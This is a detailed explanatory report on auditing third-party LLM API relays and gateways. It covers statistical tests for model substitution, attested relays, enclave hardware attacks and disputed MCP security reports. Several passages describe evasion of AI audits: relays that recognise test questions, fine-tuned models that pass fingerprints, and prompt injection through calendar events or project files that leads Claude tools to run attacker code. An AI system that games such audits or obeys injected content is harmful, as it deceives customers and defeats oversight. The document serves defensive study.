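LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity for each release, leaving no long-lived key for attackers to steal. But the October attacker had the real pipeline sign the release, so a keyless signature would presumably have been valid too. Comparing the release with a package rebuilt from LiteLLM's public source code could have exposed the difference, because the attacker had built the release from another repository.

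Suppose the company on the coding-agent path uses LiteLLM as its gateway and installed version 1.107.0 that morning. The company correctly assumed in its threat model that the gateway runs the software its administrators installed, but it also needed to assume that this software was not malicious, which was false. The gateway's log can help show that the gateway did not introduce the mystery library only if the attacker did not control the gateway at the time, so an investigator should first find out which version was running when the library arrived.

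The company could have avoided both poisoned releases, without detecting either, if its package proxy had held back new versions for a day. PyPI quarantined the March packages in about 40 minutes, and LiteLLM froze the October one in under two hours. But a fixed delay would also have held back August's patch for the flaw that leaked provider keys, so the company would need a quick way to let urgent patches through.

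## What a customer can prove from answers and bills

A relay can forward every tool call faithfully and still use a cheaper model than the one the company pays for, keeping the difference in price. The company can't look inside the relay, but it has the answers, the usage figures that come with them, and the bill. It can also open its own account with the provider and ask the official model the same questions.

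Researchers use statistical tests on many answers to check which model a relay is using. Comparing single answers tells a customer little, because models choose their words partly at random and even an honest service's answers to the same question vary. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the relay can add hidden instructions that determine the reply.

### Three ways to compare a relay with the official model

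Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole batches of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the suspect service and to a trusted reference, and scores how alike two answers are by counting the positions where they match. If *k* is this similarity, *y* and *y′* are reference answers to a prompt, and *z* and *z′* are the suspect service's answers to it, the test estimates

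E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E means the average. The result is zero if both sides produce the same distribution of answers. It grows when answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. To rule out chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and count how often the shuffled piles differ as much.

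With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The changes it was meant to detect included quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company, and found that 11 differed from the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

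*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the claimed model. The local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, so the auditor can score each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The auditor then finds where the suspect answer's score falls among the 100 local scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the positions from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are.

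The method requires a local copy of the model, which seriously limits its use because nobody outside the providers has a copy of Claude or GPT-6. It also almost never detected 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models in the main test.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does without the local copy by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on common facts, and a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others give different answers. In a test of four models, each repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and the other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

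KBF has the official model propose numerical facts and keeps those it answers consistently. It then asks again to measure how often the official model contradicts itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, *p*₀. If the suspect service contradicts *k* of *n* stored answers, KBF calculates the probability of at least *k* contradictions at rate *p*₀ and flags the service if that probability is below 5%. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding question generation.

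| Test | What the auditor needs | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Many answers from a trusted reference | Same settings on both sides | Harmless changes in format or instructions can set it off |
| Rank-based uniformity | A local copy of the model | Same settings, faithful local copy | Works only for models with published weights |
| KBF | Access to the official model, fresh questions | Roughly independent errors, stable reference | Detects only differences that affect the chosen questions |

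False alarms matter because they can lead customers to accuse honest relays. Zhu and colleagues found that the model equality test flagged one service's Mistral model every time, because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test still flagged the model about a fifth of the time. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the model was genuine but had different instructions or settings. The equality test raised 29 alarms and KBF raised none. The equality test was right by its own standard, because new instructions do change the distribution of answers, but a customer who wants to know whether the *model* changed would draw the wrong conclusion.

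KBF also detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a relay. However, its developers ran these comparisons themselves and collected the reference answers through OpenRouter, with the provider fixed. The result therefore assumes that OpenRouter, which is also an intermediary, was honest.

### When the relay replaces only some answers

Suppose the official model answers 90% of an auditor's questions correctly and the substitute 50%. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of answers needed from each side is roughly

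*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the mean of the two accuracies and *d* is the difference between them. If the relay replaces every answer, *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.4, so *n* is 21. If it replaces one in ten, its accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. Then *p* is 0.88, *d* is only 0.04, and *n* is about 1,060.

| Share of answers replaced | Relay's accuracy | Answers needed per side |
|---|---|---|
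| 100% | 50% | 21 |
| 50% | 70% | 64 |
| 25% | 80% | 204 |
| 10% | 86% | about 1,060 |
| 1% | 89.6% | about 91,600 |

Questions that separate the two models more sharply reduce these numbers considerably. If the official model got 99% right and the substitute 10%, about 104 answers per side would reveal a relay that replaced one answer in ten. The formula assumes independent answers, so asking one question five times gives less evidence than asking five different questions.

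Wu and colleagues simulated partial substitution by mixing official answers with those of cheaper models, using 25 questions asked five times each. Their test flagged 94.1% of the mixtures in which Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a tenth of Claude Opus 5's answers. It flagged only 4.0% when GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, and 77.7% when Luna replaced half. Luna is a cheaper model from the same family with more recent knowledge than Astra, so questions about recent events can't be used to tell them apart. These rates are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers.

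An estimate of the share of answers replaced also doesn't identify which ones the substitute wrote. If the company showed that its relay replaced one answer in ten at random, the developer still wouldn't know whether the official model chose the unexplained library.

### Twenty relays in October 2026

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates through recommendations from AI models, community lists and web searches. Ten relays charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. The researchers compared each relay's accuracy with the official model's on the 25 questions for each model. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, or if it was at least 20 percentage points and close to significant.

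The researchers flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result missed the usual 5% threshold. A stricter count gave seven against one, which would arise by chance 2% of the time, but they added it after the main comparison missed the threshold and warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

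Some differences were too large to be noise. One low-price relay's "Opus 5" answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. Others were small, and a gap of 5.6 points adds one flag to the count, the same as a gap of 59 points.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine had a flag both times, five lost theirs, two gained one and 19 never had one. One relay that charged the official price went from slightly better than official Astra to 24.8 points worse. It sometimes answered that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This fits a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model. Another relay gained its flag only because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and excluding refusals removed the difference.

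Wu and colleagues also looked for malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests for code and setup instructions. Automatic screens flagged 91 for review, and all were harmless. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate of confirmable additions below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But the requests were simple and separate, with no credentials to steal and no agent running commands. The test might have missed a relay that alters tool calls only under particular conditions, as two in Liu and colleagues' study did.

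In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls that the request had forbidden, 24 of them from one relay. The relays returned none in the second round, and the official APIs returned none in either. The calls did no harm because they named a dummy tool and the researchers didn't run them. The relay might have changed the request, or its supplier might have ignored the restriction. Either way, the developer's agent should enforce its own restrictions and reject any call it has forbidden.

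For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API, a discrepancy that accuracy tests can't detect. On one question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,416, most of them cached, which means the provider had stored them from earlier requests and charged less for them. Hidden instructions added to every request would explain the extra tokens, and so would false accounting.

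Six relays let customers read their balance automatically. At all six, the balance fell by the reported tokens times the listed prices, to the cent. One of the six, R11, was also among the five relays with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. At R11's listed prices, the input for that short question would cost about 17 times as much as 36 tokens, though still less than a tenth of a cent. On a coding agent's much longer requests, a fixed surplus of this size would be proportionally smaller.

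The researchers acknowledge that they did not choose the relays at random, that they expanded the sample after a pilot, and that they sent every request from the United States. Repeated answers to the same questions aren't independent, which may make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers didn't retest the official models against themselves on the same schedule, so nobody knows how often a flag would appear or disappear without any change at the relay. None of the flags identifies the model that answered, and an exact match between usage and the bill doesn't show that the provider processed those tokens.

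### Research that relied on relays

The same uncertainty affects published science. Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers from two leading 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then looked for other projects that used those services and identified 187 papers that had used 17 shadow APIs between them. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of these papers.

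The researchers then tested three of the services, with eight models on each, between September and December 2025. One test, LLMmap, sends a set of prompts and finds which model on a list gives the most similar replies. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so its error rate alone can't explain 11 mismatches.

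Its individual identifications are less certain. Two services' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test. Such a small model is unlikely to do that well, so LLMmap may have picked the wrong match or the services may have mixed models. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for the official model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

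Either problem can distort a paper's conclusions. With one method of getting models to answer harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the versions from the three services scored about 0.67. A safety study that used any of these services would have made Gemini look safer than it was. With another method, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on one service and 0.02 on the official one, so using that service would have made the method look twice as effective.

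This doesn't show that the 187 papers are wrong, because the researchers tested only three of the 17 services, and did so after many of the papers had appeared. But authors who didn't keep their raw answers may now be unable to check, especially as four of the services have closed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that authors report the exact endpoint and access dates, repeat identity checks during data collection and publish the raw responses.

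Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) present a wider set of checks, GateScope, in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They tested ten commercial relays. A classifier trained on official answers recognised 97% of new answers from the official GPT-5. For the nine relays that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of answers, depending on the relay.

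GateScope also tests memory. Over 25 turns, the researchers told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, changed the favourite to Transformers, and asked about both at the end. Official GPT-4o passed in all five runs. One relay's GPT-4o passed the last two checks in only one and two runs, respectively, perhaps because the relay had cut the conversation short or used a weaker model. Another relay's GPT-4o-mini also differed from the official one, but it remembered better, which most customers would not object to.

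In the billing check, eight of the ten relays charged for GPT-4o exactly what their listed prices and reported usage implied, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. One relay with no discrepancy still charged about four and a half times as much as the official API for the same conversations. Another reported 365,000 output tokens where the official API reported 201,000. A customer therefore has to check the listed price, the token count and the final charge separately.

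Response times are weaker evidence, because a slow or erratic relay may be switching models or may be busy. Lin and colleagues use delays only to support other findings.

### Difference, substitution and deception

To conclude that a service differs from the reference, the company needs official answers collected at about the same time with the same settings, a threshold based on how much the official model's answers vary, and preferably a repeat of the test. Most of the results above support only the conclusion that a service differs.

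To conclude that the relay substituted another model, the company also has to rule out other causes, such as hidden instructions, less reasoning, a shortened conversation or a new refusal policy. These can have large effects. When Wu and colleagues removed an instruction to refuse unknown questions during an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is better evidence than a low score, especially if different kinds of tests agree on the match. A record from outside the relay, such as the provider's confirmation that it never received the company's request, would be better still. The company would probably need the relay's help to get such a record, because the provider can identify the traffic only as coming from the relay's account.

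Deception is harder to establish because it depends on what the operator promised and knew. The terms of service may permit a fallback model, the operator's supplier may have switched the model, or the operator may have misconfigured its own software. Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive model claim" for a service that is sold under one model's name but whose fingerprint matches another's. They state that the term doesn't establish intent, so their figure of 45.83% is not a count of dishonest operators. To show deception, an investigator would want the relay's routing settings, its suppliers' invoices or its internal messages.

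Outside tests could also provide some evidence of intent. If a relay used the official model for well-known test questions but a cheaper one for disguised versions of the same questions, the switch would probably be deliberate.

### Relays that recognise tests

A relay that recognises test questions and sends them to the official model weakens every test described here. Suppose it replaces all ordinary answers but recognises 90% of the auditor's questions. To the auditor, it looks like a relay that replaces one answer in ten, so the auditor needs about 1,060 answers per side instead of 21. If it recognises every question, it passes as often as an honest relay would, so a pass is no evidence of honesty. Any estimate of the share of answers replaced would describe the test questions, not the company's own traffic.

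Recognizing a test mostly helps a relay hide differences, so a failed test still counts against it. But an operator can also disguise the substitute model itself. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a demonstration that developers can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests as a stronger one. An operator could then serve the weaker model and present the passed test as proof of good faith. Zhang and colleagues report that several relays now display "model verification passed" badges. Such a badge is weak evidence if the relay knew the test questions in advance.

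Auditors can make their test questions harder for a relay to recognise. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations. KBF generates new questions for each reference, and the auditor can keep those questions private. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge that KBF gives no security against a relay that recognises its questions perfectly.

Because the company on the coding-agent path runs its own gateway, it could also wait until the relay has answered, then send a random sample of the real requests to the official API. The relay couldn't treat the sampled requests differently, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. The company would pay twice for the sample, and it would need a large one because two good answers to a coding request can differ a great deal. This option also requires an account with the provider, which rules it out for customers who use a relay because the provider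 doesn't serve their country.

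## Evidence that an intermediary cannot forge

Statistical tests can show that the relay's answers differ from the official model's, but not whether the command that installed the unexplained library reached the gateway as the provider sent it. The company can establish that only with evidence that is specific to one answer and that a dishonest relay couldn't forge. Remote attestation can supply such evidence without the provider's help. The relay's hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the company decides whether to trust that program before sending it anything.

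### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The endorser, typically the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce trustworthy evidence. One party can have several roles. On the coding-agent path, the relay's server would be the attester, the maker of its hardware would be the endorser, and the company would be both verifier and relying party.

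The program runs in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read or change what happens inside. In Xie and colleagues' design, an attestation works as follows.

1. As the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash *m* of the exact program it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and *m* is called the measurement.
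2. The company's software sends a random number *n* that it has never used before.
3. The enclave adds *h*, a hash of the certificate for its own encrypted connection.
4. The hardware signs *m*, *n* and *h* together with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement is called a quote.
5. The company's software checks the signature, checks that *n* and *h* match the current connection, and checks that *m* = *m*\*. It got *m*\* earlier by auditing the program's source code and building the program from it.

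Without *n*, the relay could replay a quote it had saved while running an honest program. Without *h*, it could pass on a genuine quote from an honest enclave elsewhere and decrypt the traffic itself. Xie and colleagues tested the protocol with a program that searches for attacks under the Dolev-Yao model. They removed the checks one at a time and found that the protocol needed all of them.

The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement dates from when the program started, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program leaves *m* unchanged. The audit in step 5 also matters because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out, a program with a backdoor gets an accurate measurement too. LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 would have produced a valid quote if a relay had run it in an enclave. A company that accepted only the measurement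 of a version it had audited would have refused to connect.

### A relay whose operator can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues' relay, AEGIS, runs only three jobs in the enclave: decrypting the customer's connection, passing requests and answers on unchanged, and holding the list of permitted provider addresses. The operator's ordinary server handles customer accounts, provider keys, billing and the choice of upstream account. For each request, the server gives the enclave a provider key and the name of a destination, and the enclave looks up the address in its own list. The operator therefore can't have the plaintext sent to an address outside that list.

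A small program on the customer's side, the sidecar, runs the checks before it sends the prompt, and sends nothing if any check fails. The most similar open-source gateway lets customers verify its signature only after they have sent their prompt, which is too late to keep the prompt secret. AEGIS also protects each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, because a coding agent may act on a tool call before the answer is complete.

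Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack from Liu and colleagues' study, including altered tool calls and copied credentials. All four succeeded on an ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. The operator of AEGIS never holds plaintext to read or alter, so the system doesn't have to detect an attack to prevent it.

The relay code in the enclave is 851 lines long. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the open-source gateway. To test whether customers could realistically audit the code, the researchers planted ten flaws, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a flaw in the clean version. The test was small, and the researchers designed the flaws themselves. The trusted computing base also includes the enclave toolkit, the base image and the hardware.

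AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code added 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the protection itself adds about two. A four-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. Calls to real models took around a second, so few developers would notice the delay.

These results rest on the assumptions that the provider and the model are honest, that the hardware and its signing keys are sound, and that nobody issues a fake certificate in the provider's name. They also depend on nobody attacking the enclave physically or through side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through signals such as timing. One of the three upstream services in the tests was OpenRouter, which also decrypts traffic, so on that path AEGIS protects the content only as far as OpenRouter.

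The operator still sees the size and timing of each message, the account, the provider and the number of tokens. Earlier research reconstructed text from the sizes of the encrypted pieces in a streamed answer. A relay operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper because all the traffic passes through its machines and it can generate training examples with its own accounts. Padding every piece to a standard size inside the enclave would help, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet. The operator also keeps the usage records, so AEGIS doesn't stop it from overcharging.

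### Primary route A, fallback B

An operator that can't alter a request may still choose where it goes. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, let the customer attach a contract to each request:

*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*_Π).

*R* is the set of permitted routes, each specifying a provider, model, account and address. *R*₀ contains the routes where the request may start. *F* lists the permitted switches from one route to another, with the failures that allow each switch. *k* is the maximum number of attempts, and *h*_Π is a hash of the agreed price list.

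Suppose the company wants route A and will accept route B only if A fails in a way that justifies a retry, such as a timeout. With two attempts allowed, *R*₀ = {A}, *R* = {A, B}, *F* = {(A, {timeout}, B)} and *k* = 2. Wang and Tian work through five possible histories.

| What happened | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | Accept | The request started at A |
| A times out, then B succeeds | Accept | A timeout permits the switch |
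| B succeeds and A was never tried | Reject | B isn't a permitted start |
| A fails in a way that rules out a retry, then B succeeds | Reject | This failure doesn't permit the switch |
| A times out, then B succeeds at a different address | Reject | The address doesn't match route B |

Attesting the program can't distinguish the accepted histories from the rejected ones. The first four use only permitted routes, and one program with one measurement could produce any of them, depending on the instructions it received after it started. AEGIS has this gap because its operator may choose any destination on the enclave's list, so a request sent straight to B would pass every check. Building the rule into the program would close the gap, but then every new customer, route or price would require a new measurement and another audit.

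Wang and Tian instead attest a program that enforces whatever contract it receives. The program combines the customer's contract with the operator's own signed policy and permits only what both allow. When the answer is complete, it signs a record of every attempt, a hash of the answer, the usage that the provider reported and the expected charge

β = [λ_i(*n*_i − *n*_c) + λ_c*n*_c + λ_o*n*_o] / 10⁶.

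Here *n*_i is the number of input tokens, *n*_c the number of those that were cached, and *n*_o the number of output tokens. The λs are the agreed prices per million tokens. For example, at prices of $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the charge for 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens is $(30,000 + 2,000 + 12,500)/10⁶, or about 4.5 cents. The company can repeat this calculation and compare it with the bill. If false accounting caused the surplus tokens that Wu and colleagues found at five relays, such a record would have exposed it.

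A dishonest operator can still cause a switch to B. It carries all the network traffic, so it can delay A's until the program gives up and switches. Wang and Tian accept that network delays can trigger this kind of permitted fallback. But the record would list each timeout, and a company would have reason to be suspicious if its requests to A timed out far more often through the relay than through other connections.

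Wang and Tian advise customers to hold back irreversible actions until they have checked the record, so a coding agent would have to wait for the whole answer before installing a package. The record contains hashes of the request and the answer. These don't reveal the text directly, but someone who has narrowed a request down to two candidates can use the hash to work out which one matches.

The evidence for the design is fairly early. The researchers completed 30 live requests through an enclave, each with only one permitted route, and tested fallback against simulated providers. On a single computer without an enclave, the protection added 0.44 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile.

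### Signatures, public logs and checks on the computation

No provider currently signs each answer together with the request that produced it. If providers did, the company could check a tool call without either design. The relay could still read everything, and because the signature would cover the exact text, a relay that converts formats would have to pass on the original as well. AEX, a 2026 proposal by Yongjie Guan, extends signing to paths with several trusted intermediaries.

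An append-only public log, or transparency log, addresses the risk that a dishonest operator could give one customer a special version of the program and a matching measurement to expect. AEGIS requires the operator to publish each release in a log that anyone can read. The sidecar checks that the release is in the log and that the log still contains everything it contained at the last check. One customer can't tell whether the log's operator shows other customers something different, so independent witnesses have to compare copies. A log also doesn't establish whether a release is safe. Logging the malicious LiteLLM release would have helped investigators afterwards but would not have protected anyone that morning.

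None of this establishes what the provider's computers did. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap way to check a multiplication. To check that *AB* = *C*, where all three are *n* by *n* matrices, the customer picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Checking an *n* × *n* matrix product *C* this way takes about *n*² steps, instead of the *n*³ of ordinary multiplication, and a wrong *C* will probably fail. Slalom, a 2019 system for running neural networks, uses this kind of check so that an enclave can verify the work of a faster, untrusted processor. But a customer would need the provider to set up such a check and commit to a fixed set of weights. The check would then show only that the answer came from those weights, not that they belong to the advertised model.

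The provider can also run the whole model in an enclave and let customers verify the enclave's attestation. Apple does this for some of its own services. With this approach, customers can use only the models that the service hosts, which rules out most of what people use relays for.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Attested relay (AEGIS) | The relay | Whether it chose the right route, whether the bill is correct, which model the provider ran |
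| Attested relay with a contract | The relay | Whether a timeout was genuine, which model the provider ran |
| Provider's signature | The provider | Who read the traffic, which model the provider ran |
| Public log | The relay, the log's operator, independent witnesses | Whether the release is safe, whether the relay is running it |
| Check on the computation | The provider | Whether the weights are the advertised model's, who read the traffic |

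No method in the table shows that a tool call is safe. If an attacker uses a bug report to trick the official model into generating a tool call that installs a malicious library, all of these checks can still pass.

### The attacks of 2025

The weakest assumption behind attested relays is that nobody tampers with the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that violate this assumption. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its socket.

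| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel servers, and broke AMD's protection too |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Read secrets from Intel enclaves, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

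KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. The cost figure for WireTap comes from The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in earlier work put the price of such equipment at around $170,000.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches the memory can learn to recognise values without breaking the cipher. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but Chuang and colleagues explain that changing the encryption let Intel expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

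Stolen attestation keys do more damage than stolen data because they let the holder sign a quote for any program. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected software, including the front end of a language-model service, and still passed attestation. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected graphics processors by borrowing a genuine attestation from another computer.

As long as the keys are secret, a quote that passes all the company's checks is strong evidence that the audited program is handling the company's requests. A relay with a stolen key can produce such a quote at any time, so the quote is then no better evidence than an entry in the relay's own log.

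### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks like these. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the product's threat model. Intel (2025) said it didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for Battering RAM or WireTap, and told customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It did recommend a memory-integrity setting on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

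The reply is a sound defence of what the companies claimed. Intel published the exclusion in 2021, and AMD's technical paper also contained it, so neither invented it after the failure. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that specialises in this technology, go further and say that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude them. They describe an unusual division of trust. A cloud company usually houses the machine and runs the software that controls it, but under AMD's threat model the customer trusts the company only to house the machine. That fits a customer who worries about hackers, or a rogue employee with remote access, at a cloud company that guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose.

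The reply doesn't help a customer whose adversary owns the machine. The owner can open the server at any time, and the attack equipment costs less than a laptop, so the case that the threat model excludes is the normal one for this customer. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the owner already has. If the relay cheats, the customer loses its source code and passwords, while Intel and AMD lose very little. The threat model is therefore unsuitable for this use, even though every claim derived from it may be true.

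Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) accepts that the attacks need physical access, but objects that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This misdescribes what Intel and AMD promised in their technical documents, but it is closer to how people use enclaves. Chuang and colleagues found several services that had adopted them specifically so that users wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machine. Birkholz and colleagues had already warned that physical possession makes many attacks possible, and that a verifier may therefore trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own.

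### Who holds the machine

Intel's advice to consider physical protection is hard to act on, because an ordinary attestation quote shows what kind of chip signed it but not where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can show a valid quote while secretly running the enclave on hardware it physically controls.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations certify the machines they guard. Every chip has a unique identifier, which is in either the quote or the manufacturer's accompanying certificate. The organisation signs certificates listing its own chips' identifiers, and the verifier checks that the chip that produced the quote is among them. A key stolen from a relay's own server fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has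 a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. A relay could certify the servers in its own office, so the company has to insist on a signer with no reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host for the same reason, and suggests large cloud providers, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter.

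Both AEGIS and Wang and Tian's prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, on machines in Amazon's possession. The three attacks targeted other companies' enclaves. A relay operator that rents one of Amazon's machines can't easily attach anything to its memory, but the company has to trust Amazon not to do so. Physical security doesn't stop every attack, either. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a side-channel attack on Intel's protected virtual machines that runs entirely in software. The attacker needs control of the host system, which a cloud company has and its tenants normally don't.

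If the company's relay had run AEGIS on a machine that Amazon holds, a valid quote would be strong evidence that the relay didn't insert the command that installed the library. The company could then concentrate on the model, the bug report and the package proxy. If the relay had run the same program on a server in its own office, the company would still have reason to suspect the relay.

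## What counts as a compromise

Even if attestation ruled out the relay as the source, the company would still have to decide whether the unexplained library counts as a compromise. The model may have picked it on its own, and the developer had given the agent permission to install packages.

A compromise is an event in which a stated security goal G fails in a particular system at a particular time. Whether an event is a compromise doesn't depend on the attacker's powers C or the assumptions S. If the company assumed that its relay was honest and the relay steals a password, the company has suffered a compromise, even though its claim about eavesdroppers is still true.

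Whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on C and S. A vulnerability is a flaw that would let an attacker with no powers beyond C make G fail while S holds, so finding one refutes the security claim. If the vendor adds an assumption to S, the same flaw can stop being a vulnerability even though the software hasn't changed. In several disputes in 2026, vendors replied, as Intel and AMD had before them, that they had never promised to prevent the attack.

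| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A property that could contribute to a violation | The agent starts programs named in a project's files |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker within the threat model could use to violate a goal | The agent starts them before the developer has agreed to anything |
| Compromise | A violation that has happened | One of these programs copies the developer's cloud keys |
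| Misuse | Use of legitimate access for a harmful purpose | A paying customer uses a model to plan a break-in |
| Policy violation | A breach of a rule, even if no security goal fails | A developer connects an honest but unapproved MCP server |
| Reportable breach | An event that a law or contract requires someone to disclose | The relay loses a list of its customers' names |

One event can belong in several rows, depending on whose goals are being considered. VentureBeat describes an attacker who broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, with Claude doing most of the technical work. Claude also identified a control gateway at Monterrey's water utility and tried a list of passwords on it, but failed to get in. The security firm Dragos, which analysed the campaign, did not consider this a product vulnerability in the traditional sense, because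 Claude had worked as designed. The attacker misused Claude and compromised the government organisations, but did not compromise the utility's control systems.

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability partly as something that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so a vendor's published threat model isn't the only standard. In practice, many vendors assign the CVE numbers for their own products. Their view of what they promised therefore has a lot of influence on which flaws get a number, and people often treat that number as proof of a vulnerability.

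### Four reports that Anthropic turned down

The largest of these disputes concerns local MCP servers. An application starts such a server on its own machine by giving a command to MCP's software development kit (SDK), which runs it. The application and server then exchange text through standard input and output, an arrangement called the stdio transport. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the SDK will run any command. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running it.

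Running the command is harmless when the application's developer wrote it. In April 2026, OX reported that many products let outsiders write the command. On LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI workflows, outsiders could do this without logging in, and OX found 915 copies open to the internet.

The other three reports concern Anthropic's own applications. In February, the security firm LayerX showed that text in a calendar event could lead Claude Desktop to run code through one of its extensions, which are local MCP servers. In May, Utevsky of Adversa AI showed in *TrustFall* how a project downloaded from the internet can start a program of the attacker's choice once a developer opens the project in Claude Code. The same week, Mitiga described how a malicious software package could route Claude Code's connections to tool servers through an attacker's proxy and collect the access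 tokens. Anthropic turned down all four reports.

Put together, the replies from Anthropic and other vendors amount to an argument:

1. The user agreed to the configuration that started the program.
2. Code on the user's machine already has the user's rights, so the attacker gained nothing new.
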